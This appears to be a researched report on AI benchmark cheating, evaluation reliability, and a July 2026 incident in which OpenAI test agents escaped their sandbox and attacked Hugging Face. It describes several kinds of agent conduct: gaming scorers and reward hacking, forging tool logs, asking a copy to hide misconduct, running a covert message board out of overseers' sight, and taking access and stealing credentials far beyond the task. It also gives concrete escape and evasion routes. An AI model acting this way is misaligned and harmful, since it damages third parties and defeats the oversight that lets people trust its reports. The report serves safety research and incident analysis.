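How often agents cheat in an ordinary test depends on how many tasks contain a usable shortcut, how often agents find it and how often they then use it. An experiment with planted shortcuts puts one in every task and often makes it easy to find, so researchers can't use BaitBench's 57.1% to estimate what share of another benchmark's scores is false. Such experiments are better suited to comparisons, because a researcher can change the prompt or the file permissions and keep everything else the same.

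The choice of task can also raise the rate. Before they built BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues tried five agents on *autoresearch*, an open-source project in which an agent runs experiments to improve the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating in a limited number of runs, even after telling agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results. They then turned to smaller tasks, partly because agents doing open-ended work could always find another honest change to try. Thaman's tasks keep the scorer's files near the agent's own, which is closer to common practice, but they also include decoys.

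Some environments contain shortcuts by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model in many environments, reports that 60 of them returned some form of the reference answer to the model. In one collection of coding tasks, 519 of 2,698 still had the finished code in the project's version history. Models used such leaks during early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026). They copied fixes from version history and recovered missing code from other copies in the environment, including in tests on SWE-bench Verified. Neither paper gives the share of runs in which models used a leak. To measure that, testers have to search the logs of ordinary runs, as AISI did and as CAISI did with its past evaluations.

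Some agents look for an answer even when none is there. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from large software projects, with three runs per task. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked the network, so the agents could not find the official fix. Eight of the models still searched for it at least once, in version history, elsewhere on the disk or online. The only action flagged for Claude Opus 4.8 was inspecting installed packages while repairing a build problem, which Gui regards as normal engineering. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke such searches and reports no overall rate. Gui also argues that models learn the habit in training environments that leak answers, but did not compare models with and without such training.

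The most serious case that AISI describes also began by accident, when a set-up mistake made a cyber task impossible. The agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

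## Whether tests keep pace with the models they measure

When a tester finds a shortcut in the log of a run, someone has to decide how to count that run. In June 2026, this decision changed METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) counted the cheating in three ways, got three very different results, and considered none of them a robust measurement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

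Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model passes, which is of little use to testers once the best models pass nearly all of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a scale based on human working time instead. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent has about a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete.

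METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task under much the same conditions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

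p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, k the steepness of the curve and h the 50% horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success on average, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That average can hide large differences between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

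The horizon is very sensitive to results on the longest tasks. If an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, a curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 19 hours. If the tester then reclassifies one in ten of the eight-hour runs from fail to pass, the eight-hour pass rate rises to 70% and the horizon jumps to about 210 hours. The tester still does not know how the agent would do on a 210-hour task, because the curve extends past the longest tasks tested.

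### Three results from one set of runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

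| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first result puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, and that the last is nearly seven working weeks.

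All three methods have problems. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate what the model can do, since agents also cheat on tasks they could complete honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The standard result is not a safe lower limit, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

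METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also change how often a model cheats, which fits the large effect of instructions in ImpossibleBench.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement, the most important one for safety, on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and its own measurement contributed little. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

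GPT-5.4 showed a smaller gap of this kind a few months earlier. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a score of 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with exploits allowed. The article is AI-generated, so its figures need checking. If they are right, allowing exploits raised the score by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and more than twenty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

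### Too few long tasks

Even if the model had not cheated, METR would have had trouble measuring ability at this level. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks used to estimate its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more.

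The larger collection was adequate for about three months. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that limit, and so is the top of the interval for the third.

Estimates had become very uncertain even below 16 hours. In early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She points out that there are few very long tasks and that the times humans take to complete them are more often guesses.

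Better human timings would be expensive. Three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task take three weeks of skilled work, and METR also has to pay for the attempts that fail. Testing the agent takes less time, but still at least one to two weeks per model, partly because the software that runs the tasks often breaks. In May, METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

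*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined how much the human times matter. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double across models, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

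The rate of progress is therefore better established than any one model's level, but it is still hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using the 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots that show such irregularities alongside the horizons, especially as testers add longer tasks.

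### Longer tasks and real work

METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

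More than six months had passed since METR's warning about the 16-hour limit. The same summary gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. At that rate, the horizon of the best models would have roughly tripled while METR was preparing the new tasks.

Some of the additions test judgement, which a program cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that horizons based on automatically scored tasks overstate how well models do at less well-defined work.

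OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are far shorter than the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest count gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Success also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

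Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart gives a badly misleading picture of current ability, and that the gap is growing. The gap is real, but part of it exists because METR and OpenAI measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than the project's regular staff would. Its tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because they are the company's estimates of its own products. They show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

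### Errors in the tasks

A time horizon or percentage score is only as reliable as the tasks used to measure it, and audits in 2026 found serious errors in three of the best-known benchmarks.

In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for.

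The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362.

Errors like these matter more as models improve. A model that scores 40% on SWE-bench Verified fails 300 problems, most of which are probably sound. A model that scores 80% fails only 100, and as many as 82 of those could be faulty, in which case the score shows very little about what the model still cannot do.

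SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If that rate holds across the 731 tasks in the version BenchJack attacked, around 220 are broken. OpenAI says it uses evaluations like these in safety decisions, and that flawed ones can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

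FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch had earlier put the error rate at 7% to 10%, according to *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, an article on the investor site Value The Markets. After people checked the problems, the final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

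According to the change log, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in the fourth. It also removed 5 from the first three tiers and 7 from the fourth, leaving 338 of the original 350. The marketing agency Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore seem to have distorted the scores more than the comparisons between models.

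### How well testers repair their tests

These audits are also the best evidence that testers can keep up. Epoch published a corrected benchmark 32 days after its first public warning, and AI tools helped it find the errors. Stronger models may therefore make tests easier to check, although they also make them harder to design. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March and rebuilt its collection of tasks twice in 2026, and OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

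Finding the errors seems to be the slower part. Experts had vetted both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before release, and model scores on both had been published long before the audits of 2026. A single review before release is evidently not enough, particularly for problems that no model can yet solve, because the scores don't show whether such a problem is hard or broken.

Some newer tests avoid stored answers. Epoch AI (2026) tests models on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The problems were unsolved when Epoch chose them, so there was no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. Epoch links to public proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. This approach requires a reliable way to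 check new solutions, which is available for formal proofs but not for most other work.

### Where no measure exists

METR does not publish a time horizon at 99% reliability, although a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised might care more about that than about the horizon at 50%. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but this is an extrapolation. Time horizons also do not measure whether a developer can confine an agent, and confinement failed at OpenAI the month after METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

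It is also unclear how much cheating testers miss. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, and METR saw the model reason about the test environment. If a later model appears to cheat less, it may have become more honest or merely better at avoiding detection. METR says a conventional pre-release test cannot distinguish between the two, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

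## The break-out from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark reached the internet through a service meant for installing software. They broke into Hugging Face and stayed there for about two and a half days. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. They learned on 20 July that their own agents were behind the attack, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

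Three accounts cover most of the incident. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote and did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. The three researchers did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of what OpenAI knew before the attack comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

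### A service that every sandbox could reach

The benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the run and intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access. The agents got software packages from an internal service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory.

Such a service connects to the outside network and keeps copies of the packages it fetches in storage that many agents can reach. Agents can use this storage to pass messages to each other. If a flaw in the service lets an agent choose the address it contacts, the agent can also send requests to the internet through it.

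Many of OpenAI's workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials, so agents could exchange messages by leaving files there and reading those left by others, without exploiting any flaw. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents could therefore notice others installing packages before any of them had left a note.

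Reaching the internet required exploiting flaws, including some that JFrog did not know about. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the notes for a later release of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI later found that an agent had first stored a file in the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the service asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to leave their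 own.

By 26 May, the notes had grown into a message board, and agents used information from it to reach the internet through a flaw in the service. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and noticed agents with internet access they should not have had. OpenAI does not describe any response.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated research workload found Hugging Face users' access keys on the public web. They used the keys to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. This happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI has found no link between the two episodes.

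On 11 June, OpenAI began training the "highly persistent" experimental model that later led the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This model also had access to the package service and to the messages that earlier agents had left in it.

On 26 June, agents attempting ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw that gave them administrator rights over the service. They created their own administrator accounts and installed extensions that let them run commands on the service.

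The clearest warning came the next day, a Saturday, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The unauthorised attack may have looked like part of the test, since the test tells agents to attack software.

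The agents kept running commands on the service and exchanging results for another week, until the load made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders returned after an alert on 5 July and this time found the unauthorised account and the extensions. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. It removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

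According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed, or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days before the repair began, but the information had not reached those leaders. The repair therefore dealt with a compromised server and the flaws that had exposed it, but left in place a service that could reach both the sandboxes and the outside world. Many of the patches that followed BenchJack's audits had the same weakness.

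### From the sandbox to the open internet

On 6 July, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the service came back online, an agent used it to open a public bug-tracking page.

The message board returned that afternoon, when agents found another place in the service to leave notes. According to Wijk and colleagues, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Removing the shared credentials had therefore not stopped the agents from communicating. Within a few hours of the first message on what became the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

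On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and a second agent did the same later that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

The agents also gained access to systems outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark, on the public internet. Agents took control of the application's container and used it to send requests and launch attacks. They found a leaked password to an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store credentials and attack tools. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

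OpenAI and Hugging Face give different times for when the agents gained their outside base. OpenAI dates the first code that its agents ran in the Modal customer's container to 08:30 UTC on 9 July, and full control to 11:34. Hugging Face dates the first command with full control to 04:01, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The difference affects estimates of how long the agents had a base outside OpenAI's control, but matters little for the outcome.

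### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that its users upload. Its software trusted the settings that came with a dataset too much. A benchmark scorer makes the same kind of error when it runs an agent's answer as code. Early on 11 July, an agent used one flaw to make a Hugging Face machine return its files, including credentials for live systems. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board, where agents in other runs could use them. A different flaw let agents run commands on the machine, which they first did at 16:07 UTC.

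From there, they mostly advanced with valid credentials. The workers, which were the machines that processed datasets, had access to keys to other systems, and those systems held more keys. One stolen credential belonged to a shared account that connected several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed as a unit. Citing Hugging Face's timeline, noze reports that a set-up error had given this account administrator rights. OpenAI says that less than 13 hours passed between the first command on a single worker and administrator-level access across several clusters.

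On 12 July, the agents used another stolen key to connect the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's private network, and from there they reached the company's source code. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to include the change, which set off the repository's automatic tests. Hugging Face cut off network access that day. The last agent action it recovered took place at 14:14 UTC.

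The experimental model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated the command-execution attack on a different worker. Others used stolen credentials to read rows from private datasets.

### How many agents and how many actions

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents, more than half, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so only a small minority joined the board.

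These counts are approximate. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data.

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which it usually rounds to 17,600. According to noze, the agents took 3,779 of these actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The total includes the agents' work on their outside base before they entered Hugging Face, so it overstates the number of actions inside the company. The agents may also have taken actions that investigators could not recover.

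According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site and gained full control of at least one underlying machine.

### What the agents took

Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents accessed. Their names and files suggest that all five held challenges or solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to the excerpt from Hugging Face's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also saw operational records of search queries to the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or hosted applications.

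*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the figure of five is easy to misread because it counts only customer content. OpenAI's list of what its agents obtained is much longer. They downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They collected credentials for its databases, private network, cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They copied a 731 MB private CyberGym file and a smaller benchmark archive. They also read rows from private datasets, but OpenAI does not say whether all of these datasets belonged to the five.

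Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of the public traces from 25 September, adds that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about their evaluation.

Some of the stolen material also became public, because the agents often moved data by uploading it to public Hugging Face repositories, sometimes in encrypted form. A security company's monitoring system found two of these repositories, catalogued 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. *Dead drops in public*, the company's article in SC Media, reports that the objects included stolen files with their contents largely intact. The uploads to these two repositories cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days.

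According to noze, the agents read one of Hugging Face's internal databases but did not write to it, and network records rule out bulk copying from it. However, OpenAI's timeline records large-scale copying from Hugging Face's cloud systems on 13 July, including the complete history of one code repository.

The accounts also differ on the source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to code or new branches (separate working copies of the code), while OpenAI says that its agents changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal. OpenAI adds that the branch was later gone and that nothing from it entered a release, which may explain why the review found no changes.

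### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Several of Hugging Face's tools had produced warning signals, but the system did not rank them as urgent enough, and nobody connected them as the attack developed. The attack also happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. According to Swarm traces, the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

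While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside base. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. Hugging Face already knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but did not know which model they used or who was running them. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement.

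OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still running. On 13 July, they had taken administrator rights over the rebuilt package service through another unknown flaw and stolen a key that let them create new administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents based on a different experimental model found a copy of this key, along with code for using it, in storage that anyone on the service could read, and became administrators again.

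At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of the machine running one of the containers. They also gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent captured the flag in the challenge OpenAI had set.

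OpenAI did not yet connect this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from the account at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

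Twelve days had passed since the agents reached the internet from the rebuilt service. OpenAI might have taken even longer, because the activity that triggered the alert on 19 July was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents, and much less in research workloads such as these.

Containing the agents took several more days. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the experimental model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

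### Which controls failed and which held

| Organisation and control | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: separation between runs | Failed | Agents exchanged messages through the package service, even after OpenAI removed the shared credentials |
| OpenAI: limits on the package service | Failed | Agents used unknown flaws to reach the internet and gain administrator rights |
| OpenAI: barrier between sandbox and host machine | Failed | Agents took control of host machines on 9 and 19 July |
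| OpenAI: block on direct internet connections | Held | It refused a direct connection on 9 July, but the agent went round it |
| OpenAI: alerts | Worked in part | Tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none exposed the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on |
| OpenAI: response to alerts | Failed until 19 July | Staff let the evaluation continue in June and resumed testing in July |
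| OpenAI: records of the runs | Held in part | Logs survived, but some showed misleading actions |
| OpenAI: protection of customer systems | Held | OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products |
| Hugging Face: checks on uploaded datasets | Failed | Datasets could expose files and run commands |
| Hugging Face: limits on credentials | Mostly failed | Workers gave access to powerful keys, though permission checks refused some requests |
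| Hugging Face: ranking of alerts | Failed at first | The company did not connect the signals in time to prevent the intrusion |
| Hugging Face: protection of published software | Held | Published packages and container images remained unchanged |
| Modal: separation between customers | Held | Agents controlled one customer's container but did not compromise Modal's platform |

Several of OpenAI's controls depended on the package service. The block on direct connections worked as designed, but it had to leave that service open, and the service could reach the internet. When agents took over the service, they undermined both the separation between runs and the network limits. The host barrier failed on 19 July because the machine ran an operating system with a recent flaw that was already public.

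The reliability of the run records is harder to judge. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate the records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could make it look as if they had run a different command, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. These accounts can both be correct if the logs were left intact but recorded the commands that the agents only appeared to run. In that case, anyone who relied on those transcripts alone would have misread some of the agents' actions.

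From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted container image in the package service's storage with one of their own. The agents' code could have run automatically if OpenAI's test system had started a container from that image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the image, but it does not say that a safeguard prevented this.

### Other organisations and later corrections

Public accounts first described an attack on one company. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* cites a later Reuters report that the agents had also reached a Modal customer's environment. OpenAI's August report confirmed this and added that agents had used a customer's account at Organization 1, a company it still did not name. OpenAI found no evidence of other harm to that company's systems, and it began to preserve and remove the files that agents had left there. It also reported further flaws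 in Artifactory to JFrog and worked with JFrog to check the fixes. *Swarm traces* reports that agents uploaded vulnerable container images to Docker Hub, a public site for sharing them.

OpenAI's description of the main model changed too. In a 21 July statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the company called it an "even more capable pre-release model". The August report calls it a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. That makes the incident weaker evidence about a coming product, but it also means that most of the damage came from a model OpenAI did not plan to release.

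Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the attack lasted. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered activity spans about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of them. Willison's timeline dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, the day of the public disclosure, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July.

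## Why OpenAI's agents left their tasks

OpenAI instructed each agent to exploit one particular flaw in one target program. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face instead. Most of them probably had tasks that no model had solved, and their reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. OpenAI has since found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

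### What ExploitGym asks

The benchmark in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) consists of 898 known flaws in real software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and related browsers, and 193 are in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the faulty program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission, and prove it has done so by retrieving a flag that it has no permitted way to reach.

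To pass the test, an agent must capture the correct flag by exploiting the flaw the task specifies. Real programs often have several flaws, and an agent may find an easier one, so a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack used the specified flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs passed the judge. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. Some agents had concluded that the specified flaw was useless and looked for a different way in.

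Such a conclusion can be correct. Automatic tools found many of the flaws by feeding programs strange inputs until they crashed, and a crash does not always give an attacker control. Wang, Schiller and colleagues checked that each input triggers its flaw, but they do not have a working attack for every task, because such attacks are very hard to write, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Their paper, which has two co-authors from OpenAI, appeared in May 2026, so the company had reason before the July tests to expect some impossible tasks.

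Wijk and colleagues describe one such task, given to the agent that started the main message board. The target program discarded the faulty code's output, and the agent concluded that the flaw could never lead to the flag. Such conclusions can easily be wrong. In another task, the flaw caused only a harmless error in the released version of the program, yet GPT-5.4 turned it into a working attack, with several standard defences switched off.

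### How many tasks were impossible

According to OpenAI, no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A task that no model had solved was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Agents stop once they solve their task, which may explain some of this difference, because those that can't solve it have longer to find the board.

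Wijk and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360, cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. The May paper gives no percentage, so the estimate seems to come from elsewhere.

Both figures could be right, because they count different things. An agent can capture the flag through another flaw even when the specified one is useless. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not use the judge that checks whether an agent did this. If OpenAI counted any correct flag as a correct answer, some impossible tasks are missing from its count of 198. About 70 to 160 missing tasks would explain the gap, which is plausible because 43% of the flags that GPT-5.5 captured in the original study came from runs that failed the judge's check.

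OpenAI's figure could also be too high, because an unsolved task may be difficult rather than impossible. The models in the original study solved only 239 tasks between them. OpenAI's count implies that models have since solved at least 461 more, although OpenAI may have counted more generously. Results also depend on the settings. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, but only 45 of those when Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated them with standard defences switched on. Nobody has established exactly how many of the tasks are impossible.

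### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get their flags. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything except the specified flaw. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and they expected the judge to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained another way. Some thought they had already ruined their chances just by seeing the flag.

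According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were wrong to think they had to get past a judge. OpenAI's version of the test had no judge, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Much of the work on the message board, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around a check that did not exist.

Agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. To study the agents' reasons, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

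| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To gain access or credentials for wider use | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

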